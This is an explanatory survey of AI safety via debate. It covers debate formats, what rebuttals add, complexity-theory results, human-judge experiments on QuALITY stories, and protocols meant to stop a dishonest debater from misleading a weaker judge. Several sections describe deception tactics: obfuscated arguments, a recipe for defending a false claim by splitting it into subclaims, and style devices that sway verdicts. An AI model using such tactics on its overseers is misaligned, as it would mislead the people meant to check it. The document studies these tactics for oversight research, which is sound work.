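# Single-turn versus multi-round AI debate and the value of rebuttal

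## How AI debates are structured and what a rebuttal is for

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks an answer. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems. Debate is set up as a zero-sum game in which each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the judge's verdicts supply the training signal.

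Such a method is needed because human ratings have limits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model merely to sound truthful. A second expert with the opposite interest makes the rater's task easier, because the rater only has to decide who has the better of a particular dispute rather than work out the answer from scratch. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the 2018 paper, compares this to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

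Debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that could hold in one setting and fail in another. The claim is about refutation, so a debate in which nobody replies hardly tests it. Their comparison with the board game Go also shows why replies matter. A novice who sees one move by a very strong player cannot tell whether it is good, but can count the score if an equally strong opponent answers and the two play to the end.

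### The holiday example

Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a person who asks two agents, Alice and Bob, "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska, but the person cannot tell whether a better destination exists. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the debate ended there. Alice replies, "Bali is out since your passport won't arrive in time." The person had forgotten about the passport, so Alaska now looks better. Bob then replies that "expedited passport service only takes two weeks", which puts Bali ahead again.

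After each reply, the last speaker's answer leads. A judge who stopped after two speeches would have chosen Bali, after three Alaska, and after four Bali again. So more argument does not bring the judge steadily closer to the truth. If Bali really is the better choice, Alice's objection turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and Bob's answer was needed to correct it. This is why Irving and colleagues end the debate when one agent resigns because it expects nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

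Debaters also may not change the subject. If Alice had used her second speech to say "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should have lost, because Bali was then a sufficient answer to Alaska. Each reply attacks the previous statement rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, so the debate follows a single branch of an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both players are strong, that branch is evidence about the whole tree. In an idealised version with perfect players, each added statement lets debate solve a harder class of problems. Real debaters are imperfect, so experiments are needed to measure how much a reply helps a real judge.

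### Turns, rounds and rebuttals

A turn is one speech by one debater. A round is a stage in which each debater speaks once. An opening statement is a debater's first speech. A rebuttal is a speech that answers a specific claim the other side has already made. In a single-turn debate, each debater makes one statement and never answers the other. A multi-round debate has two or more rounds, so each side can reply.

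Within a round, the debaters may speak simultaneously or sequentially. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines the two formats by what each debater can see. In a simultaneous round, both debaters see only the earlier rounds. In a sequential round, the second debater also sees the speech the first has just made. The sequential format therefore allows one more rebuttal. Of the 2*n* speeches in a debate of *n* rounds, 2*n* − 2 can answer the opponent in the simultaneous format and 2*n* − 1 in the sequential one, or four and five speeches in a three-round debate.

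A debate can run for several rounds and contain little rebuttal. Michael and colleagues asked judges to rate on a scale from 1 to 5 how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments. Human debaters averaged 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 1.6.

Researchers also count turns and rounds differently, which makes their results easy to misread. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers, with no replies. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added one counter-argument per side, so "two-turn" means four speeches. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) counts a pair of simultaneous arguments as one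 round.

Another family of protocols assigns no answers in advance. In proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer and a second assesses or attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, name their versions by the order of speeches: A is a solution alone, AB adds a critique, and ABA adds the first model's reply to the critique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, start with an answer, then run two rounds of speeches.

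| Source | Its label | What the debaters produce |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | two round debate | one statement each, two in all |
| Parrish and colleagues, follow-up study | two-turn debate | one argument and one counter-argument per side, four in all |
| Khan and colleagues | three rounds | three speeches each, six in all |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | three rounds, or three turns | three speeches each, six in all |
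| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | ABA | solution, critique, reply: three in all |
| Elasky and colleagues | two speech rounds | an answer, then two speeches each |

The meaning of "rebuttal" also varies. In the ABA protocol, it refers only to the last speech, although the critique before that speech also answers a specific claim and so is a rebuttal in the sense defined above. Comparing A with AB measures the value of the first reply, and comparing AB with ABA measures the value of the reply to it. Elasky and colleagues' "openings-only" debate likewise drops the later speeches but keeps the critic's judgment of the proposer's answer. An experiment can therefore find that rebuttals add nothing even though its condition without them still includes one.

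### QuALITY and the hidden text

Much of the evidence comes from one set of reading-comprehension questions, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts, mostly science-fiction stories, that average roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each question has four options and was written by someone who had read the whole text. To find the difficult questions, Pang and colleagues gave five people 45 seconds each, enough to skim or to search for a phrase, and gave others unlimited time. A question went into the HARD subset if most of the people with 45 seconds got it wrong and those with unlimited time settled on the right answer. This subset has 3,360 questions. When new readers with no time limit later answered a sample of them, the majority vote was right on 89.1%.

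Debate researchers cut the four options to two, assigning the correct answer to the honest debater and a tempting wrong one to the dishonest debater. In a hidden-text debate, both debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only what they quote. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per speech, including up to 250 in quotations that the software verified as verbatim. Everything else in a speech could be false. Because the stories are fiction, the judges had almost no other evidence, and in 91% of debates they began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. Judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, therefore has a floor near 50% and a practical ceiling around 90%.

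The design isolates a gap in knowledge. It is less useful for studying gaps in skill, where the judge has all the material but still cannot follow the reasoning, so Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic questions to their 2024 study.

### Consultancy

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers, the judge asks questions, and nobody argues for the other answer. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length and quotation limits so that a round of consultancy could hold as much text as a round of debate.

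Michael and colleagues describe the arrangement as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the rater faces one knowledgeable source that may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also taking part in a consultancy. However, Kenton and colleagues concede in their 2024 study that the 50/50 assignment makes the baseline easy to beat, since a model left to itself would usually argue for the correct answer. They therefore also test open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it chooses.

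Consultancy is also a limited baseline for measuring the value of rebuttal, because it has no opponent. When multi-round debate beats consultancy, the gain may come from hearing a second side, which a single-turn debate also provides. Separating that effect from the effect of rebuttal requires comparing debates with and without replies.

### What a further round could do

Most obviously, another round gives the judge more evidence. Under the quotation limits that Michael and colleagues set, two debaters could together reveal up to 1.8% of an average story in each round, so a second round doubles how much of the text the judge could see. This benefit does not depend on rebuttal, since two debaters who ignored each other and kept quoting would also provide it, and a longer opening statement might too.

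A reply can also expose a false claim, as in the passport exchange. Khan and colleagues' general reason for going beyond one reply is that a judge may find it hard to tell whether a criticism is correct, and a criticism of that criticism can then help. How much a reply adds depends on what the opening statements have already covered, since a debater who knows the rival answer in advance can rebut it before anyone has defended it. In an example from the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, an alien ship has captured some travellers. The correct answer is that the ship's main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer says bounty hunters instead. The counter-argument against the wrong answer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is decisive, but the opening argument for the correct answer had already said it.

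After their single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues suspected that the lack of replies was the problem. The two arguments in each debate were independent of each other, and the researchers suggested that debate may get its strength from counter-arguments that point out specific flaws in the other side's case.

The possibility of a rebuttal may matter even if no one gives one. Michael and colleagues argue that a debater cannot succeed with claims that an informed opponent can convincingly refute, and that training on such debates should teach models not to make them. Claims that go unrefuted then become more credible. In their experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than pairs of human debaters did (402 characters against 362), yet judges did better with the debaters. They hypothesize that an opponent's failure to refute a claim can substitute for some of the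 evidence.

Deterrence is hard to measure because neither the deterred lie nor the rebuttal that would have exposed it appears in the transcript. Deleting the rebuttals from finished debates cannot reveal deterrence, because the debaters wrote their openings expecting a reply. Adding rebuttals to finished openings has the opposite flaw. The counter-arguments in the two-turn study responded to openings from the single-turn study, whose writers expected no reply.

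Finally, a further speech gives the dishonest debater another chance to persuade. In the alien-ship example, the counter-argument for the wrong side calls the correct argument deceptive and insists that the ship was a trap. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far style alone can move a verdict. In their debates about detective stories, each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal with devices such as needless jargon, padding or fallacies, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. Across 369 participants, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one model judge, so typical rhetoric may have a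 smaller effect. Because they altered the argument and rebuttal together, the rebuttal's share of the effect is unknown.

### Corrected and spoiled verdicts

Since a rebuttal can repair a verdict or ruin one, its effect on accuracy depends on two rates. Let *p* be the judge's accuracy before the rebuttal, *c* the share of wrong verdicts that the rebuttal corrects, and *s* the share of right verdicts that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, so the change is

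(1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*.

In 400 debates with *p* = 0.75, *c* = 0.20 and *s* = 0.05, the judge is right in 300 and wrong in 100 before the rebuttal. The rebuttal corrects 20 of the wrong verdicts and spoils 15 of the right ones, a net gain of 5, or 1.25 percentage points. The gain is small even though *c* is four times *s*, because there are three times as many right verdicts to spoil as wrong ones to correct. If *s* rose to about 0.067, the rebuttal would spoil 20 right verdicts and the gain would be zero.

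Rebuttal produces no net gain when *s*/*c* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the judge's accuracy before rebuttal, *c* is the share of wrong verdicts that rebuttal corrects, and *s* is the share of right verdicts it spoils. For a judge at 50% accuracy, this happens when the two rates are equal. For a judge at 90%, a rebuttal that corrects a fifth of the errors does net harm if it spoils more than about 2.2% of the right verdicts. The benefit of rebuttal should therefore be easiest to see when the opening statements have left the judge confused.

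If rebuttal leaves accuracy unchanged, either it changed no verdicts or it changed equally many from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In the second case, a more discerning judge might have kept the corrections and resisted the other changes. The formula doesn't measure deterrence, because deterrence changes the opening statements and therefore *p* itself.

Published accuracies often give only the net change, but that is enough to set a minimum for either the share of wrong answers that debates corrected or the share of right answers they spoiled. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recorded judges' answers before and after three-round debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so the debates must have corrected at least 28% of the wrong answers, and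 more if they spoiled any right ones. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068), so the debates spoiled at least 7.4% of its right answers. These figures cover opening statements and replies together, so they show how readily a debate can move verdicts in either direction, but not which speeches moved them.

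## What additional rounds add in theory

The theoretical case for longer debates comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory different problems need. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They give the debaters unlimited computing power. They find that the number of speeches determines which yes-or-no questions this judge can settle after hearing perfect debaters.

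### Climbing the polynomial hierarchy

Without any speeches, the judge can answer only the questions in P, the class that a polynomial-time program can settle alone. One speech extends this to NP, the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that such a program can check. Suppose a hospital needs to know whether any roster for its 200 staff satisfies a long list of shift rules. Finding a roster may be extremely hard, but once Alice presents one, the judge only has to check it against the list. In symbols, the answer to question *q* is yes if ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) = 1, meaning that some speech *x* makes the judge accept.

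Now suppose the roster must still cover every ward whichever 20 of the 200 fall ill. There are more than 10²⁷ possible sets of absences, so the judge cannot test Alice's roster against them all. In a rebuttal, Bob names 20 people whose absence he says would leave a ward uncovered, and the judge checks only that case. If a robust roster exists, Alice can present it and no reply will break it; otherwise, Bob has a winning reply to anything she presents. The formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, which means that some proposal survives every objection. Questions of this form make up Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

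A third speech lets Alice answer the objection, for example by calling in replacements from a small reserve. The question is then whether there is a roster such that, for every set of absences, there is a set of replacements that restores cover. Each further alternating speech adds another "for every" or "there is" and moves the question up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of speeches may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is which player wins under perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

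| Speeches | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge can work out the answer alone | P |
| 1 | Is there a proof that the judge can check? | NP |
| 2 | Is there a proposal that survives every objection? | Σ₂P |
| 3 | Is there a proposal for which every objection has an answer? | Σ₃P |
| *n*, fixed | The same pattern with *n* alternating speeches | Σ*ₙ*P |
| Polynomially many | Anything answerable with polynomial memory | PSPACE |

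Each class contains the ones above it in the table. Complexity theorists conjecture that each is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved this for any of them. If two neighbouring levels of the hierarchy were equal, every higher level would equal them too, and any fixed number of further speeches would add nothing.

Even if the conjectures hold, they concern which problems become solvable as questions grow without limit. A three-round sequential debate has six speeches and so corresponds to Σ₆P, but that does not predict how much more accurately a person will judge a debate about a short story after six speeches than after two.

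### When neither side hears the other

Every speaker in this hierarchy has heard the preceding speech, whereas each writer in the single-turn debates that Parrish and colleagues ran knew the rival answer but not the argument for it. This single-turn format matches the class S₂P, which Ran Canetti described in 1996 and Russell and Sundaram studied independently in *Symmetric alternation captures BPP* (1998). A question belongs to S₂P if some statement for the correct answer beats every possible statement for the incorrect one. If the answer is yes, then ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, and if it is no, then ∃*y* ∀*x* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 0.

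Some hard questions fit this format well. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether the cheapest delivery route visits the northern customers first, and no two routes cost the same. Each debater submits a route that fits their answer, and the judge adds up the cost of each. The honest debater wins by submitting the cheapest route, without knowing what the other side will submit.

With the robust roster, by contrast, if no roster survives every set of absences, Bob can always look at Alice's roster and name 20 people whose absence breaks it. If they must speak at the same time, Bob has to choose the 20 without seeing her roster, and Alice may have one that copes with exactly those absences. In that case, neither side has a statement that beats everything the other could say. The sequential format requires only that for every *x* there is a *y* that refutes it, whereas the simultaneous format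 needs one *y* that refutes every *x*.

S₂P contains NP. It also lies inside Σ₂P, so a two-speech sequential debate can settle any question that one simultaneous statement per side can. No one has proved whether it can settle more. Russell and Sundaram offer some evidence that S₂P is smaller than the set of questions that a two-speech debate can settle whichever side speaks first. They construct an oracle (a black box that answers one kind of question in a single step) relative to which the two sets differ, although their construction restricts how programs may consult it.

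A second simultaneous round settles the roster question, because Bob can read the roster in the first round and name the absences in the second. Repeated simultaneous rounds form their own hierarchy, whose levels together cover the same questions as the polynomial hierarchy. But Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous play may be noisier or harder to learn. Economists have separately modeled who gains from speaking last.

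### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The large gains at the top of the hierarchy come from using each reply to shrink the dispute. For example, a calculation might start at 1 and apply the rule "double it and add 1" eight times. The correct result is 511, but Alice claims 515. In each round, she states the value at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and Bob says which half contains an error.

| Round | Alice states | Bob disputes | Steps left |
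|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 after step 4 | steps 5 to 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 128 after step 6 | steps 5 and 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 63 after step 5 | step 6 | 1 |

The judge doubles 63, adds 1 and gets 127, not the 128 Alice stated, so Alice loses. She could have made step 6 correct by stating 63.5 after step 5, but then step 5 would have been wrong and Bob would have disputed that. A false total always leaves an error in at least one half. If Alice had claimed 511 and given true midpoints, every step would have passed the check and Bob could not have won.

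Each round halves the disputed part of a calculation, so eight steps take three rounds, and doubling the number of steps adds one more. A calculation of just over a million steps takes twenty rounds, yet the judge still checks only one step. Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice gives totals for the two halves of a range, Bob says which total is false, and they repeat the process on that half. After *n* halvings, the judge tests whether a single number is prime. For *n* = 100, the debate takes 100 rounds to cover a range of more than 10³⁰ numbers.

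Longer speeches can replace some of these rounds. If Alice splits each disputed claim into 100 parts instead of two, three rounds are enough to search a million steps. At the extreme, she writes out the whole calculation in one long opening, and Bob points to one wrong line in a single rebuttal. The debaters need many short rounds only when the full calculation is too long to write down.

### The 2018 image game

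Alongside the theory, Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two programs saw the whole digit, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, for a total of four or six, so these were sequential debates of two or three rounds. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six random pixels, and the programs chose their moves by searching ahead through possible games.

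| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, dishonest player may change its digit | Debate, dishonest player commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column overstates the benefit of debate because the judge chose between only the two claimed digits, while the judge given random pixels chose among all ten. In the third column, the debate judge also chose among all ten, and debate still raised accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. The gap between the two debate columns also shows the value of making the dishonest debater commit to a claim in advance.

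None of this measures the effect of rebuttal. Irving and colleagues didn't test a version in which the players chose their pixels without seeing each other's, and the six-pixel game gave the judge more evidence as well as another round. The players also couldn't make false statements about the pixels.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. In their illustration, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, Bob says it is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. The dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game, but they played it only informally.

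### What the theory assumes

The results assume perfect play. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE. They also describe a possible training cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again.

The judge must also get the final check right, because the verdict depends on it once the dispute has narrowed. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. If both debaters accept a premise that the judge wrongly rejects, neither has a reason to defend it. Length is less of an obstacle in theory. A judge who can follow only three consecutive statements of a 100-statement debate can still reach the right verdict if each local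 check is sound, though people may find judging this way harder than reading the whole exchange.

Narrowing works best when the parts combine by a simple rule such as addition. Many real judgements depend on weighing several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary, but they are unsure whether this gives the right result in general.

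Most importantly, Bob has to know which half contains the error. With unlimited computing power he always does.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges (*Debate update*, 2020). They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

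Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number published as a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this with the subclaims that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one subclaim must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate, because an honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing for primality. They find their physics examples more worrying because the dishonest arguments in them resembled honest ones.

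They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. A debater chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. Splitting each assertion in the same way gives four claims with one false, and ten levels of splitting give 1,024 claims with one false. An honest debater who has to guess at every level has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the error after ten rounds, so further rounds can make a flaw harder to reach. In the midpoint game, ten rounds were certain to reach the error because Bob could locate it.

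The judge cannot reject every long argument that depends on all its steps, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics, and each already had about 30 claims. To favour the honest side on a single claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in that claim. They give only worked examples, which do not show how often the tactic succeeds. They are also less sure that it matters in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters have easier options, such as being ambiguous or changing the subject.

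Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is NP with a checker that may use random numbers. Russell and Sundaram proved that MA lies inside S₂P, the class for one simultaneous statement per side. Judged by these classes alone, extra rounds no longer serve their original purpose of widening the range of questions that debate can settle, but they may still reduce the amount the judge has to check.

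### Cross-examination

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had already introduced cross-examination in *Writeup* (2020), which helps stop dishonest debaters from exploiting ambiguity. Such a debater can make a vague claim early on and later give it whichever meaning suits the point under dispute. With cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the claim and has not seen the later debate. The debater must either settle the details in advance, which exposes the flaw, or risk contradicting itself in answers that the opponent can quote. In human debates, a teammate who has read only the earlier part takes the place of the copy.

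For debaters with unlimited computing power, this raises the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. It does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the saved copy of the dishonest debater can't locate the flaw if the debater never knew where it was.

### Writing the argument out in full

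Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by limiting debate to problems with a complete argument that people could check step by step. Their protocols treat human judgement as an oracle that the judge should consult as little as possible, and the number of consultations stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater needs little more computation than the reasoning itself requires, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

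One version uses the halving game, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. The other uses cross-examination, in which Alice writes out the whole computation and the judge checks only the place where Bob says she made a mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to judgements that people disagree on. In their example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, and excludes one study because she estimates a 75% chance that a human would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob disputes the estimate, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings stays small only if small shifts in individual judgements do not change the final conclusion much.

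The drawback is that the full argument must be written out. This suits a long contract, where people could in principle read every clause. It does not help when a model reaches the answer through learned intuition and cannot produce a checkable argument of manageable length.

### How much of a debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits the judge reads from the question and the transcript. Suppose the disputed computation is a circuit of a million logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the location of one he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20-bit location, the gate's output and its two inputs, a total of 23 bits from a transcript of more than a million.

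They prove that for every problem in PSPACE, a judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length. The judge can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on all *n* of its bits requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits. For a question a million bits long, they give a figure of around 20, but that is the lower limit. If checking the original debate took a circuit with *n*² gates, their method would still need only about 43 bits.

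They also prove that a debate works equally well without a particular round if the judge never reads anything from that round, whatever the question and whatever the debaters say.

These results again assume debaters with unlimited power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models behave this way. In most experiments so far, judges have read whole transcripts.

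### Arguments that survive a few errors

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues return to arguments too long to write out, but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Human judgement settles the last claim.

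Suppose Alice obfuscates an argument with 100 subclaims so that neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Alice cannot profit by picking one at random, because it is almost certainly true and Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if each claim splits into a small, fixed number of parts, Bob can always find estimates good enough to prevent a dishonest Alice from winning on average. This takes him moderately more computation than Alice uses.

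The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when a few subclaims turn out to be wrong. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion of a ρ-stable argument changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims has ρ = 100. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because the protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem caused by the definition of stability.

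Adding levels also reduces the reward for honesty. An honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the final check can be worth up to 1.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol for the same class of problems. Alice loses at once if Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her and that a majority is enough. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support her, so a random pick exposes a false subclaim about a quarter of the time. If she had claimed only 50 papers, one error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding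 it might be as low as 1 in 50.

This protocol gives honesty a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate does, because the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. But Bob's chance of following a lie to the end shrinks with every level. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, so it takes about 190 repetitions to have a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every claim would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, of them. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only use human judgement by asking questions and receiving answers.

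In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols in which a single prover convinces the judge without an opponent. The protocols work for computations that tolerate a small share of wrong oracle answers or that use an oracle with a particular algebraic structure. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could exploit such structure in human judgement, since doing so would essentially require reading the code that produces that judgement.

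## Written arguments and counter-arguments under a time limit

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues at New York University tested very short debates on people in single-turn and two-turn studies. Judges in both could open the story that the question was about but did not have time to read it all.

In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, a forum note on the single-turn experiment, Bowman (2022) explains that the group was working towards "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts try to get reliable answers from a capable but untrustworthy source, and experts check the results only at the end. The group counted anyone who had spent about 20 minutes reading a story as an expert on it, and wanted to know whether people who had not read it could still answer hard questions about it. Language models of the time coped poorly with long texts, so the group hired skilled writers to produce the arguments.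 This meant that weak models could not be the reason if judges failed.

### One argument for each answer

Parrish and colleagues chose 14 freelance writers from 112 applicants. The writers read each story in full and, for each question, defended one of two answers in up to 500 characters. They also attached one to three quotations from the story, called snippets, of up to 250 characters each. When a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, because incorrect answers are harder to defend. The finished dataset covers 112 texts and has 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

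The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then pressed a button that started a 90-second timer and revealed the story and any help the condition provided. Clicking a snippet took the judge to that place in the story. When the time ran out, the story and the help disappeared, and the judge had 30 seconds to choose an answer.

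Workers answered questions in three conditions: with the story alone, with the story and snippets, and with the story, snippets and arguments. Three workers answered each question in each condition, and no worker answered the same question in more than one condition.

Parrish and colleagues broke down accuracy by how they had selected the wrong option for each question. Either it had fooled at least three of the five hurried readers in the QuALITY project, or most readers of the full text had named it the best decoy, or both.

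| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every row, snippets raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 percentage points, and adding arguments to the snippets lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points. About half of the questions are in the top row, so adding arguments lowered overall accuracy by roughly 2 to 3 points. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

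Judges who had both snippets and arguments did better than judges who had only the story, but the snippets-only condition showed that the improvement came from the evidence the writers had picked out. Without that condition, the experiment would have seemed to show that debate works.

Snippets may have helped mainly by showing judges where to look. Pang and colleagues asked people who had read the full texts how much context each question needed. These readers said 81.3% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two, far more than fits in 250 characters. But a judge who clicked on a snippet could read the lines around it.

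Judges seem to have spent little time on the arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets but no arguments, and 57 seconds with both. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words and take around 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so most judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story and snippets.

A survey of 91 workers is consistent with this result. In it, 51 said they had used the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them as too misleading. Workers who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Ignoring the arguments was sensible, because one in every pair defended a false answer. Bowman, replying to a reader of the forum note, said that one argument was usually quite misleading, but that judges short of time could not reliably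 tell which.

Judges also favored arguments with more words and more snippets. Every ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 points more likely to choose its answer, and every extra snippet made them 4.2 points more likely. Arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly in length, so the preference for longer ones did not help judges choose the correct answer.

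Carelessness probably doesn't explain the poor results. About a tenth of the tasks were easy attention checks, some of which paired the wrong answer with an argument or snippets about a different question. The median worker got 88.9% of these checks right.

### One counter-argument for each side

Parrish and colleagues hired new professional writers (ten according to the main text, twelve according to the appendix) to supply the replies that the single-turn study lacked. Each writer saw both answers and both existing arguments, replied to one of the arguments, and could add snippets. Writers supporting the correct answer earned 20 cents for each judge who chose it, and writers supporting the wrong answer earned 75 cents for each judge they steered away from the correct one.

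Most writers did rebut the opposing argument. In a sample from four stories, 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly did so. Members of the research team, who had read those stories, also rated the writing out of 10. Openings averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. Among readers who knew the stories, then, the honest side's lead grew from 0.3 to 0.8 points.

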